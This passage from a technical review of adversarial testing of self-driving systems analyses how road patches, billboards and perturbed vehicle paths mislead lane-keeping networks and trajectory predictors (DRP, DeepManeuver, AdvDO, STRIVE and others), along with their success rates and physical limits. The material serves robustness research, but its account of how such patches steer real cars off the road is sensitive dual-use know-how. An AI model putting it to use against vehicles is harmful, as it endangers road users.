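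The result is the sequence of images that the car would see with this patch. For each image, DRP then calculates a gradient, which describes how changing the patch would bend openpilot's desired path. It averages these gradients and updates the patch. DRP repeats this process with the new patch and a newly predicted path until the predicted lateral deviation is large enough.

The gradient calculation holds the images in each round fixed, so it leaves out how a change in an early frame would move the car and alter every later view. The car's motion affects the search only through the new images in the next round, so saturation cannot remove the gradient.

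The average gives more weight to frames in which the patch fills more of the image, so distant views do not dominate. However, early steering moves the car furthest, so weighting frames by the remaining time as well might produce faster departures.

Altering recorded images works only for small movements. Sato and colleagues show that the cropped image is still complete after a shift of 1 m and a rotation of 10°. The highway car in the earlier calculation stays within these limits, since it touches the line after a shift of 0.735 m, with its heading turned by 5.4°. Altering the images also distorts objects that stand above the road, but the test clips have no traffic close ahead.

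### Whether the predicted car obeys the rate limit

Sato and colleagues say that an attack has to work over many frames because openpilot limits the steering rate, but their optimisation equations do not include this limit. In these equations, the bicycle model receives the controller's commanded steering. The car's state contains position, heading and speed, but not the steering angle, which a rate limiter would need. The equations may omit the actuation step for brevity.

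The reported times suggest that the limit did apply. In one frame that Sato and colleagues examined, the patch produced a command of 23.4°. If the steering wheel could turn to that angle instantly, the car would reach the lane line in about 0.4 seconds on either the highway or a local road, according to the kinematic bicycle model. With the limit, the shortest possible times are 0.81 seconds on the highway and 0.76 seconds on a local road, and DRP's average was about 0.89 seconds. These times don't prove that the limit applied, because a patch that needs a few frames to take effect would also delay the departure.

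If the limit did apply, the steering was probably at that limit for most of the attack, and larger output errors would have made very little difference. At 25° per second, the steering wheel takes 0.94 seconds to reach 23.4°, and the average car has crossed the line by then.

### Results on recorded roads

Sato and colleagues tested DRP on 40 ten-second clips from drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, which gave 80 scenarios. With the tightest limit on how visible the stains could be, DRP pushed the car to the lane line within 2.5 seconds in 78 scenarios (97.5%). With two looser limits, it succeeded in all 80. The average time to the line was between 0.886 and 0.903 seconds.

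Sato and colleagues also compared DRP with two simpler attacks. The first uses the same path-bending objective but optimises the patch for a single frame, with random shifts and rotations to make it more robust. They tried several frames per scenario and kept the best result. The second draws a straight white line on the road, at the most successful of the many positions they tried.

| Patch length | DRP | Single-frame method | White line |
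|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

(The 90.75% is probably a misprint, since it does not correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of 80.)

DRP's advantage is largest for short patches, which leave the least time to move the car. At 29 m/s, a car covers 12 m in 0.41 seconds, or about eight frames, although the camera sees the patch slightly earlier. By the earlier calculation, eight frames of steering at the maximum rate are just enough to move a highway car over the line, even if openpilot then corrects perfectly. A 12 m patch therefore has to work in almost every frame, while a 36 m patch can fail in some frames and still succeed.

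But the single-frame method is a weak baseline, since even a plain, unoptimised white line did better at every length. It also differs from DRP both in using only one frame and in not predicting the car's path. A fairer comparison would optimise the patch over all the recorded frames without moving the viewpoint. If that method came close to DRP, most of DRP's advantage would come from using more frames.

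Sato and colleagues used the same bicycle model and altered images to compute the patches and to score them, so errors in either would not show up in the scores. They partly addressed this by adding random position errors at every control step. DRP still succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios, even when the car was 1 m from its predicted position on average. However, 1 m is more than the deviation required for success, so the random errors may have pushed some cars past that threshold. A test with 27 starting positions is easier to interpret. Success rates ranged from 88% to 100%, and were lowest for cars that started near the edge of the lane.

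A patch may also fail on a network version other than the one it was computed for. When Sato and colleagues computed a patch for one of three openpilot versions and tried it on the other two, it worked in 63% of cases on average.

### Trials in a simulator and a real car

Sato and colleagues repeated the attack in LGSVL, a driving simulator with its own physics and rendered images. Openpilot's actuation code ran five times per camera frame, as it would in a real car, so the limits in that code applied. They started the car from 18 positions on each of two roads, and it hit a concrete barrier in every highway run and an oncoming truck in every local-road run. Without the patch, the car stayed within 2 cm of its normal path.

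The attack took 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. These times are strong evidence that a lasting perturbation can succeed despite the limits. They do not confirm the results for short patches, because the simulated patch was 70 m long, almost twice the length of the longest one in the table.

For the real-car trial, the researchers installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and placed cardboard boxes just outside its lane. At 28 mph (45 km/h), the car hit the boxes in all ten attacked drives and in none of the ten normal ones. The car's collision warning sounded in five of the attacked drives, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never engaged.

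Sato and colleagues did not use a patch on the road, however, but replaced the network's outputs with wrong ones recorded in the simulator. The trial therefore tested the real steering and its limits, but the camera had no influence on the car. If the car strayed from the simulated path, the recorded errors continued unchanged, whereas a real network might have recovered.

Sato and colleagues tested the camera separately by pointing a stationary openpilot device at a one-twelfth-scale paper model of the road. Across 45 camera positions, the patch produced steering commands of roughly 23° to 26° to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without it. Together, the two trials make an attack on a moving car plausible, but they acknowledge that they never drove a real car over a real patch. All their tests used openpilot, so the results do not show whether other lane-centring systems would fail.

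### How DeepManeuver alternates driving and optimisation

DeepManeuver replaces DRP's altered images with a full simulator, BeamNG. At each time step, it does the following:

1. Choose a target for the steering, such as full left.
2. Optimise the billboard over all the images collected so far.
3. Put the new billboard into the scene and let the simulated car move one step.
4. Record the new image and the actuated steering, then start again.

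The final test uses a single unchanging billboard, which has to lead the car through all the earlier positions before it can affect the later ones. An update that helps in the newest frame but spoils an earlier one could prevent the car from ever reaching the newest viewpoint. DeepManeuver's loss therefore has two parts:

L₁( N(img_n + η), target ) + Σ L₂( N(img_t + η), ψ_t )

Here N is the network alone, and img_n is the newest image. The sum covers all earlier images img_t, and ψ_t is the steering that the car carried out at time t. The first part pulls the network's output for the newest image towards the target. The second keeps the output for each earlier image close to ψ_t.

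Suppose the steering scale runs from −1 to 1 and the car can change its steering by 0.1 per frame. In the first frame, the network commands 1 and the car reaches 0.1. From then on, the second part uses 0.1 as the target output for that frame, so no search effort goes into preserving a command the car could not follow.

A squared error is not ideal here. If a later version of the billboard produced an output of 0.6 in the first frame, the car would still reach 0.1, but the loss would add a penalty of 0.25. An output of 0.05 would halve the car's steering but add only 0.0025. A tester could fix this by applying the rate limit to each output before comparing it with ψ_t. Saturation would then produce a zero gradient, but this would be harmless because the car would already be steering as the tester intends.

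In the tests that compare DeepManeuver with DeepBillboard, von Stein and colleagues used a different loss:

−T · mean(x − y) = −T · mean(x) + T · mean(y)

T is the target direction, x contains the network's outputs for all images, and y contains the past actuated steering angles and the current target. During each optimisation, the angles in y are constants, so they don't affect the gradient. The search makes the average output as strong as possible in the target direction. In these tests, the steering limits could therefore influence the billboard only through the simulated car's path and the images it collected.

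The actuated angles did matter in a second set of tests, which used the squared error to make the car follow a series of target positions. The car passed within 1 m of every target in 68.4% of runs when it had to cut a corner, in slightly more than half when it had to change lanes, and in almost all when it had to hit the billboard. With a tolerance of 2 m, more than 85% of the lane changes succeeded. These tests didn't include a competing method, so they show that the two-part loss can work but not how much the actuated angles contribute.

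### When DeepManeuver stops

DeepManeuver stops collecting images when less than 60% of the car's reachable set lies on the track. It over-approximates this set for the next second from the car's current speed and maximum steering angles. Von Stein and colleagues chose 60% because at least that much of the set stays on the track in normal driving.

At 40 km/h and full steering, the simulated car turns by at most 29.96° per second. Dividing its speed by this rate gives a turning radius of about 21.2 m, so after one second the car is

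21.2 × (1 − cos 29.96°) ≈ 2.8 m

to the side. This overstates what a car driving straight ahead can do, because its wheels need time to turn.

As a rough illustration, we can treat the set as a rectangle that extends 2.8 m to each side. If the car drives parallel to the edge of the track, the rule takes effect when the car's centre is about 0.6 m from the edge. The car is more than 2 m wide, so one side is already over the edge at that point. A car that points towards the edge triggers the rule earlier.

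Von Stein and colleagues use the rule to detect when the car is approaching a state from which it cannot recover. But a car with 59% of its reachable set on the track can often still steer back, so crossing the threshold shows only that the car has left its normal range. The rule determines how many images the search uses but doesn't restrict the perturbation. The researchers counted a success only if the car crashed or left the road.

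### The re-test of DeepBillboard

DeepBillboard's original test measured steering errors while a person drove the car. Von Stein and colleagues let the network drive instead, on a straight road, a right-hand bend and a left-hand bend. On each road they tried to push the car off to the left and the right, using billboards with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 15 by 15 cells. For every combination, they computed 50 billboards with each method and drove past each billboard ten times, making 27,000 drives in total.

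They also tested DBB+, a version of DeepBillboard with two features from DeepManeuver: random noise in the images and a second recording of the normal drive. The table shows how often the car left the road or crashed, averaged over the three grids.

| Road and direction of the push | DeepBillboard | DBB+ | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, left | 0.2% | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| Straight, right | 99.1% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
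| Right-hand bend, left | 8.9% | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| Right-hand bend, right | 22.8% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Left-hand bend, left | 0.5% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Left-hand bend, right | 25.3% | 32.1% | 40.9% |
| Average | 26.1% | 38.3% | 46.9% |

DeepManeuver's average is 20.7 percentage points above DeepBillboard's. About 12 of these points come from the noise and the second recording, which DBB+ also has. The remaining 8.6 points are a better estimate of what driving the simulated car during the search adds. More than half of the total gain over DeepBillboard comes from one row, the push to the right on the right-hand bend.

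DeepManeuver did worse than DeepBillboard in three of the 18 combinations. With the finest grid, DeepManeuver succeeded in 88.6% of runs and DeepBillboard in 98.7% when pushing the vehicle right on the straight road, and the rates were 3.4% and 17.6% when pushing it left on the right-hand bend. The third difference was 0.1 percentage points. DBB+ beat DeepManeuver in five combinations, including pushing right on the left-hand bend with the coarsest grid (88.2% against 85.6%).

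DeepManeuver generally succeeded less often with finer grids, although they allow more detailed patterns. Its average success rate fell from 62.5% with the coarsest grid to 33.4% with the finest. Von Stein and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting, in which a pattern fits the collected images so closely that it fails when the test drive differs slightly.

The amount of noise also mattered. In another test on the straight road, DeepManeuver pushed the car off to the left in 3.4% of runs without noise and 45.4% with the best noise setting, while DBB+ reached only 0.8% with that setting. This is the clearest sign that new views help, though it comes from only one road and one direction.

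Many of the results in the table reflect the network rather than the method. The training track had five right-hand bends and one left-hand bend, which probably explains why all three methods so easily pushed the car to the right on the straight road. Von Stein and colleagues expect all the methods to do worse against a better network. They had to rebuild DeepBillboard from its description and published files because the available code did not run, so the original might perform differently.

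The extra driving makes DeepManeuver slower. When the search began 28 m before the billboard, DeepManeuver needed 405 seconds per perturbation, compared with 53 for DeepBillboard. Starting at 20 m cut DeepManeuver's time to 156 seconds, but its success rate in the straight-road test fell from 31.4% to 5.4% because the billboard had less time to affect the vehicle. A tester could try DeepBillboard first and switch to DeepManeuver if it fails, although switching would not help with the push to the right on the straight road.

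### Separating the steering limit from the new views

The DRP and DeepManeuver comparisons don't show how much including the steering limit in the search helps. Both methods combine new views with a model of how the car moves, while the methods they were compared with use neither. In each study, all methods were also tested on the same car in the final test, so the steering limit could not explain the difference between them.

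The two effects are hard to separate because the rate limit changes the views. With a steering command of 23.4°, the highway car reaches the lane line in 0.44 seconds if there is no rate limit, but moves only 12 cm in that time under openpilot's limit. A search without the limit would therefore optimise the later frames for viewpoints more than half a metre from the real ones.

That error might be tolerable, because DRP's patches kept working when the car's position differed from the prediction by more than that, although the random errors may have inflated the success rate. If a patch works from a wide range of positions, an accurate steering limit may not improve the search much. The final test would still need the limit, because without it the test would overstate how far the car moves.

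An experiment could settle the question by computing two sets of perturbations with updated views, one with the steering limit and one without, and testing both on the same car with the limit applied. A third set, computed from recorded views alone, would show the effect of updating the views. Von Stein and colleagues have published their code and study data, which other researchers could use as a starting point.

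### Closed-loop tests from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies include the vehicle's motion when they test a perturbation but not when they compute it. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) optimised patches on images from earlier drives, then had three complete driving systems drive past them in the CARLA simulator. Patches meant to stop the car worked against all three systems, but those meant to steer it off its path at first failed in every case.

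The steering patches changed the networks' outputs, but two of the systems, TCP and NEAT, steer towards the next GPS point on the route if the planned path differs too much from it. The patch made TCP leave its lane only after the researchers switched this rule off. NEAT kept to its route even with the rule off.

Wong and colleagues also bypassed the network and fed in a constant left turn. The cars stayed in their lanes when the GPS rules were on but left their lanes when the rules were off. A tester can run the same check before starting a compute-heavy search, because if the worst possible network output can't move the car far enough, no image can either. The result also suggests that NEAT's controller would not have blocked a stronger or steadier perturbation once the rules were off. A search with updated views might have found such a perturbation.

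These systems date from 2021 and 2022, and the tests covered only two places in one simulated town. The GPS rules also have thresholds, so a perturbation that keeps the path just within them might still work. Still, Wong and colleagues calculated that the rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in that town, so limits of this kind can matter more than the steering rate.

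In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after an attack has misled the network. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in a simulator and changed the network's desired curvature by 3% while the car crossed the supposed patch. They took the 3% figure from earlier attacks, including DRP. Without any protection, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in all 120 runs.

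| Protection | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 48.3% |
| The same driver, with checks on openpilot's commands | 45.8% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 40.8% |
| Driver (2.5 seconds), command checks and this braking system | 53.3% |
| Driver who reacts after 1 second | 77.5% |

The command checks, which imitate those in the panda, had no visible benefit. That fits the earlier finding that limits on individual commands do little against a small, lasting error. Emergency braking helped mainly because openpilot was accelerating towards a car ahead, which didn't happen in the Camry trial. A combination of driver, command checks and emergency braking that relied on the misled network prevented 47.3% of accidents on a dry road, but only 18.3% on a road with a quarter of the normal friction.

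Chen and colleagues' simulated driver prevented almost half of the accidents with a delay of exactly 2.5 seconds, which also complicates Sato and colleagues' 2.5-second criterion. However, the driver followed fixed rules, and Chen and colleagues inserted a fixed error instead of showing the network a patch, so the network's response could not change as the car moved.

In closed-loop CARLA tests, *AD²* found that perturbing the camera image intermittently was enough to make driving significantly worse. This is consistent with the one-frame bound, because repeated errors can add up if the car has no time to correct its heading between them. Tests should therefore include intermittent perturbations as well as continuous ones.

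Closed-loop runs vary even without an attack, so the measure of success has to account for this variation. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that produce written reasoning, subtracts the deviation in the normal run from the deviation in the attacked run. An attack counts as successful only if the average excess stays above a threshold for a minimum number of consecutive steps. This criterion excludes brief wobbles but still detects short, serious departures that an average over a long drive would hide.

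Simulators don't test the real actuator. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for closed-loop tests on hardware, citing attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail without affecting the complete driving system. *MetAdv* (2025) offers a platform that connects CARLA to physical vehicles. For cheaper tests, image generators could improve on DRP's altered recordings. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) generates realistic camera views from the simulated traffic at each step, but uses them to test the effect of other cars' movements.

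## Bounding the movements of other vehicles in a test

Some tests change the path of another car instead of the camera image. No camera or network filters this perturbation, so the limits have to apply to the other car.

Many of these tests target the trajectory predictor, the part of a self-driving system that forecasts where nearby road users will go in the next few seconds. Its main input is a short list of each vehicle's recent positions. The tester shifts one vehicle's positions to make the forecast less accurate, and usually scores the result by average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions. Like steering error, displacement error measures an output, so a large value doesn't by itself mean a crash.

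### Why free shifts produce impossible paths

Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 10 m/s and a dataset records its position every 0.1 seconds, so the positions are 1 m apart. A search moves one position forward by 20 cm and the next one back by 20 cm. The gaps are now 1.2 m, 0.6 m and 1.2 m, so the car slows from 12 to 6 m/s in a tenth of a second and then speeds up again just as fast. Both changes require an acceleration of 60 m/s², more than seven times what tyres can supply on a dry road.

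Sideways shifts can also require movements that a car can't make. If the first position moves 20 cm to the left and the second 20 cm to the right, the car has to turn by 33° within about a metre. This requires a turning radius of 1.8 m, less than half the minimum for a passenger car, and at this speed it would need almost 60 m/s² of lateral acceleration.

The time between positions matters as much as the size of the shift. With positions half a second apart, the same 20 cm shifts need only 2.4 m/s² in either direction, because the required acceleration falls with the square of the interval. A limit on distance alone can therefore keep paths physically possible on one dataset but not on another. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) let a search shift positions by up to 0.9 m on data with 0.1-second steps, and the resulting paths needed an average acceleration of 53 m/s².

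### Limits taken from recorded driving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues, in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the datasets they attacked to calculate the mean and standard deviation of speed, of forward and sideways acceleration, and of the rate at which each acceleration changes. In a perturbed path, each of these values must stay within three standard deviations of its mean. No position may move by more than 1 m, because a car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 1 m to spare on each side.

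If a perturbation Δ breaks one of these limits, the search scales it down to θΔ, where θ is the largest number between 0 and 1 that makes the whole path acceptable. This method is simple, but it shrinks every shift in the path by the same factor. If one sharp movement means that the shift at a single position must be cut by nine tenths, the search also cuts the shifts at all other positions by nine tenths, even if they broke no limit.

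The attack still raised the average displacement error by 167% across ten combinations of predictor and dataset. Tighter distance limits weakened the attack but did not stop it. On the Apolloscape dataset, the error rose by 239% with a limit of 1 m and by 86% with a limit of 20 cm.

In one case, a car driving alongside the ego vehicle moved by at most 0.5 m from its recorded path, and the predictor forecast that it would change lanes. The ego vehicle's planning rules then required braking at 12 m/s². Ordinary tyres can't brake a car that hard, so a test that simulates the consequences must also limit the ego vehicle's response.

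Cao and colleagues object that dataset statistics are too coarse to serve as physical limits. They point out that the highest acceleration in nuScenes, a widely used dataset of city driving, exceeds 20 m/s², while a top sports car can reach only about 10 m/s². Zhang and colleagues use the standard deviation rather than the maximum, but such outliers inflate the standard deviation too. On the data of Schumann and colleagues, which include several collisions, a search with this type of limit still produced paths that needed 49 m/s² on average, nearly as much as with unrestricted shifts.

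### Searching over acceleration and curvature

AdvSim, by Wang and colleagues, searches over a car's acceleration and the change in its curvature, and a bicycle model turns these into a path. The supplement to the paper gives these bounds:

- curvature of at most 0.2 per metre, which is a turning radius of 5 m
- a change in curvature of at most 0.05 per metre in each second
- acceleration or braking of at most 2 m/s²
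- lateral acceleration of at most 3 m/s²

For a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase, the second bound lets the steering angle of the front wheels change by about 8° per second, a third of the steering speed in CommonRoad's BMW parameters. All four bounds reflect calm driving more than the physical limits of a car. AdvSim cannot generate a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s², so a good result does not show how the ego vehicle would respond to an emergency stop ahead.

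Before the search, AdvSim samples 200,000 paths for the attacking car. It discards those that leave the road, hit another road user or cross the route the ego vehicle's human driver took in the recording. If fewer than 100 paths remain, it tries the next-closest car. During the search, it replaces every candidate with the nearest remaining path.

Wang and colleagues tested four driving systems that use laser-scanner data, and altered the scans to match each new path. With one attacking car, the share of scenes with a collision within five seconds rose from 14.5% to 42.2% for the most affected system, and from 20.4% to 25.2% for the least affected. The ego vehicle in these tests follows a single five-second plan to the end, so it might avoid some of the collisions if it could replan.

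The collision rate of a system called P3 fell from 32.0% with one attacking car to 26.9% with five. Wang and colleagues suspect that five cars leave too few combinations of acceptable paths to choose from. Retraining P3 on scenes from AdvSim cut its collision rate on such scenes from 32.0% to 17.7% and slightly improved its performance on the original recordings.

AdvDO starts from the path that a car actually drove. It recovers the acceleration and curvature behind the recorded positions, perturbs them and computes the resulting path. The recovery is difficult because nuScenes provides only two positions per second, and a car's motion can change a lot between them. Cao and colleagues therefore fill in many intermediate points first, then adjust the control inputs until the bicycle model's path runs through the recorded positions. They use AdvSim's physical bounds and keep the perturbed path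 within about 1 m of the original.

They compared AdvDO with two versions of the search by Zhang and colleagues, the original and one with corrected bounds, which used AdvSim's values and limited curvature directly. One version of AdvDO keeps the car's recorded state at the start of the observed path, and the other keeps it at the end, when the predictor makes its forecast. The table shows the average displacement error of two predictors, AgentFormer and Trajectron++, both with access to a map.

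| Attack | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ | Paths that break the curvature limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 1.88 m | 0% |
| Original search | 2.34 m | 2.53 m | 10–12% |
| Search with corrected bounds | 1.88 m | 1.93 m | 0% |
| AdvDO, end state as recorded | 2.23 m | 2.48 m | 0% |
| AdvDO, start state as recorded | 3.39 m | 3.20 m | 0% |

With realistic bounds, the original search lost about 90% of its effect. AdvDO also stays within physical bounds but does far more damage, so the weak result does not show that the predictors withstand every path a real car could drive. The weak result came from how the search applied the bounds, probably because scaling leaves most of the allowed movement unused.

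The last row overstates the danger, though, because in that version the car may end its observed path at a different place and speed, while the score still compares the forecast with the recorded future. If the car ends up 0.5 m/s faster and keeps that speed, even a perfect six-second forecast would have an average error of 1.6 m. The version that keeps the recorded end state avoids this problem and still raised the error by 0.4 to 0.6 m.

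Cao and colleagues also gave the spoiled forecasts to two planners in 150 scenes. When the planners followed a single six-second plan, the first collided in 26 scenes and the second in 10. When they replanned every half second, collisions fell to 12 and 7 scenes. Replanning also reduced the number of scenes in which the second planner left the road from 43 to 23. Replacing bad plans thus prevented many failures, even though the attack continued through several forecasts.

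Impossible paths also make poor training data. Cao and colleagues retrained AgentFormer once on paths from the original search and once on paths from AdvDO. Under AdvDO's attack, retraining on the original search's paths reduced the forecast error from 3.39 m to 2.81 m, while retraining on AdvDO's paths reduced it to 2.54 m. The original search's paths also did more harm to forecasts of ordinary traffic.

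### Rebuilding the path with smooth curves

Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, noticed that paths from AdvDO can drift away from the original, which leaves an unnatural jump where the altered path meets the recorded future. Their method first lets the search shift positions by up to 1 m with no physical limits at all. The result serves only as a reference, and a simulated car then tries to follow it:

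1. The car aims at a point on the reference path, at a distance equal to twice its speed (20 m at 10 m/s).
2. The method calculates the curvature that would take the car to that point.
3. A cap limits how quickly the curvature may change, which stands in for the limits of the steering.
4. The car moves 20 cm along an arc whose curvature changes evenly, and the process repeats.

The reference path ends at the first recorded position after the attack, so the car steers back to its real route. The path's curvature can't jump, unlike that of a path that switches from one fixed steering angle to another.

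SA-Attack raised the average displacement error by 120% across the combinations of predictors and datasets tested. Yin and colleagues also compared it with their own version of the search by Zhang and colleagues. On nuScenes, SA-Attack degraded the predictions of Trajectron++ more than the search did, and those of another predictor, Grip++, about as much. None of SA-Attack's paths needed an acceleration above 1.8 m/s², while about a tenth of the search's paths needed more than 6 m/s².

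Those accelerations are low partly because the simulated car drives at the average speed of the scene, so SA-Attack can mislead a predictor by weaving but not by braking. The method also applies its limits only after the search, which can make a perturbation ineffective, as clipping a finished plan can. SA-Attack's perturbations stayed effective enough, perhaps because a car can easily weave 1 m over two or three seconds.

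### Keeping the recorded future within reach

The attacks on trajectory predictors described so far change only the observed past. Schumann and colleagues point out that the altered car may then be unable to follow the rest of its recorded path. For example, a driver may plan to turn left in front of the ego vehicle but want to appear to be driving straight on. If the altered approach leaves the car too fast or too far over to turn, it will drive straight on. A forecast that it would do so is then correct, but it is scored as an error.

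Their method therefore perturbs 1.2 seconds of past motion and 1.2 seconds of future motion together, and uses the 0.9 m barrier described earlier to keep both near the recording. Acceleration may change by at most 2 m/s² and curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. They attacked Trajectron++ using 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator.

| Attack | Average displacement error | Average acceleration | Largest shift of the observed path |
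|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² | – |
| Free shifts of positions | 4.05 m | 53.4 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| Shifts with limits from the data | 3.07 m | 49.4 m/s² | 0.71 m |
| Control inputs, past only | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| Control inputs, past and future | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |

Most of the apparent weakness of Trajectron++ in this test came from paths that no car could drive. Without physical limits, the attack multiplied its error by 35. Limiting the control inputs reduced that factor to 9, and also requiring the future path to remain physically possible reduced it to 2.

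The last row does not prove robustness, because a search with a sharp limit might find worse paths. The barrier term pulls the path back towards the recording everywhere, not only near 0.9 m, and the search used only 15 cm of the permitted distance.

The bounds also leave two gaps. They limit curvature but not how fast it changes, so the road wheels of a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase may turn by almost 8° in a single 0.1-second step, more than three times the steering speed in CommonRoad's BMW parameters. They also don't limit lateral acceleration, and above about 45 km/h a curvature of 0.05 per metre needs more than 8 m/s². AdvSim's bounds close both gaps. The average curvature in the results stayed as low as in the recordings, so the search probably made little use of the gaps, but averages can hide short peaks.

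The limits barely weakened another attack in the same study. This attack tries to cause a real collision that the predictor fails to foresee, so it steers the car's future path into the ego vehicle's path while keeping the forecast close to normal. When positions could be shifted freely, 73.6% of the altered paths led to a collision, compared with 72.3% when control inputs were bounded. In the bounded case, the forecasts matched the recorded future about as well as they did without an attack.

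The observed path in these cases moved by only 5 to 7 cm. The predictor's input showed a normal approach, and the driver turned into the ego vehicle afterwards. Any predictor that relies on past movement would miss this turn, so the result probably reflects the limits of forecasting more than a flaw in Trajectron++. Finding out whether the ego vehicle could still brake in the remaining 1.2 seconds or less would require a closed-loop test.

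### Drivable paths that no driver would take

Physical limits determine whether a path is drivable, meaning a real car could follow it, but not whether it is plausible, meaning a driver might choose it. For example, swerving left and right every second at 3 m/s² is drivable at most speeds, but few people do it.

Zhang and colleagues found that the altered cars in their attacks kept changing their acceleration, which real drivers rarely do. A simple detector that measured this variation flagged 88% of the altered paths, but also 27% of the normal ones. Acceleration evidently varies as much in some real driving, so a tester can't use this measure to cleanly separate plausible paths from implausible ones.

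People can also judge whether a path is plausible. Cao and colleagues showed 50 of AdvDO's paths on a map to five licensed drivers, who on average thought 2.2 of them broke traffic rules. This is a weak test of plausibility, however, because a path can obey the rules and still look odd.

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, tried to build plausibility into the search. Their method, STRIVE, trains a neural network on recorded traffic to generate movements for all the cars in a scene and estimate how typical each movement is. STRIVE then searches for movements that cause a crash and penalizes unusual ones. A bicycle model at the end of the network keeps every path physically consistent.

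For comparison, they ran a search that used a bicycle model and a penalty on acceleration but no learned traffic. In 139 scenes, both methods made another car hit an ego vehicle that was replaying its recorded drive:

| Measure | Bicycle model only | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceleration of the attacking car | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| Attacking cars that left the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
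| Crashes that the ego vehicle could have avoided | 73.4% | 83.5% |

Both searches used the same vehicle model, so the difference comes mainly from what STRIVE learned about traffic. One attacking car in nine still left the drivable area. Cao and colleagues criticise STRIVE on similar grounds, and show an example in which the attacking car drives on the wrong side of the road to reach the ego vehicle. They call this a basic weakness of learned traffic models. Almost all the recordings show safe driving, so the model has few examples of how a dangerous but realistic driver would behave.

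STRIVE's design contributes to the problem by largely exempting the attacking car from its penalty on atypical driving. Because the training data contain no collisions, Rempe and colleagues found it hard to cause a crash with the full penalty in place. They therefore relax it for whichever car is closest to hitting the ego vehicle, while the other cars still have to drive typically.

In a comparison of two otherwise identical versions of the search, removing this exception and applying the full penalty to the attacker lowered the share of scenes with a crash from 34.6% to 30.5%. The attackers also drove far more typically by the model's own measure. A tester who needs plausible attackers can therefore get them while finding only modestly fewer crashes. The penalty also discourages realistic but rare events, such as a parked car pulling out, which STRIVE struggles to produce.

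Explicit rules are an alternative to learned ones. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) presents Acero, a search with seven constraints on the attacking car. Together, the constraints ensure that the attacker neither endangers itself nor breaks traffic law, which rules out wrong-way driving like that in the STRIVE example, as well as simply ramming the other car.

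Acero still found 219 attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware, another open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. In 73.3% of these attacks, the ego vehicle hit a third vehicle, a pedestrian or a fixed object. The rules change the kind of failure a search finds, because an attacker that drives lawfully and stays out of danger has to provoke the ego vehicle into a mistake. Such a mistake is much better evidence of a fault than a collision the attacker forced.

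How plausible the attacker must be depends on what the tester wants to claim. A test of whether a hostile driver could cause a crash should allow wrong-way driving, because such a driver might ignore the law. To estimate how the ego vehicle will perform in everyday traffic, the tester needs both physical limits and a check against real driving, or rare maneuvers will dominate the results.

### Leaving the ego vehicle a way out

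A drivable and plausible path can still make a poor test if no car could have avoided the crash. To prevent this, AdvSim discards every attacking path that crosses the human driver's recorded route, so at least that route remains free. However, a driver might not choose that route once the other car behaves differently.

After STRIVE finds a crash, it holds the other cars to their paths and searches for an escape, meaning a typical movement of the ego vehicle that avoids them. Rempe and colleagues tested a simple rule-based planner that replans five times a second. The attack raised the share of scenes with a crash from 1.2% to 27.4%, and STRIVE found an escape from 86.8% of these crashes.

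However, the escape search has access to the whole future of the scene. In one scene, it avoided the crash by not entering a roundabout, before the other car had done anything unusual. Some of the 86.8% may therefore have been unavoidable for a planner that must react as events unfold.

To check whether the escape search predicted which crashes a planner could avoid, Rempe and colleagues tried many planner settings on both groups of scenes. On average, 29.8% of the settings avoided the crash in scenes where the search had found an escape, compared with 11.8% in scenes where it had not. The search is therefore a useful filter, but it also rejects some scenes in which a better-tuned planner could avoid the crash. Before discarding the rejected scenes, a tester could run them with a few other planners.

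## Using reachable sets to choose tests and to set safer limits

STRIVE searches for an escape only after it has found a crash. With a reachable set, a tester can work out beforehand whether the car will have an escape and which objects around it could matter. Engineers can also use reachable sets to look for actuator limits under which no attack can cause a crash.

### Leaving out what the car cannot reach

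A simulator can produce endless variations of a scene, but many of them test nothing new. Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum (2023), in *PhysCov*, propose a way to measure how varied a set of tests is. DeepManeuver, which von Stein and Elbaum also worked on, uses the reachable set to decide when to stop collecting images. PhysCov uses it to decide which surroundings count:

1. Take the car's sensor readings at one moment.
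2. From the car's current state and dynamics, calculate the region it could physically reach.
3. Ignore everything the sensors detected outside this region.
4. Describe what remains with a simple geometric approximation.
5. Compare this description with those already collected. A new one raises the coverage score, and a repeated one doesn't.

For example, suppose a reachable set covers the next second of a car's motion. At 10 m/s, the car can't reach a van parked 25 m ahead, so moving the van to 40 m adds no coverage. At 30 m/s, the car can reach the van at 25 m but not at 40 m, so the two scenes count as different tests.

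The tester chooses how detailed the approximation is. A narrow gap and a wide one may look the same if it is too coarse, but with too much detail almost every scene counts as new and the score is not very informative.

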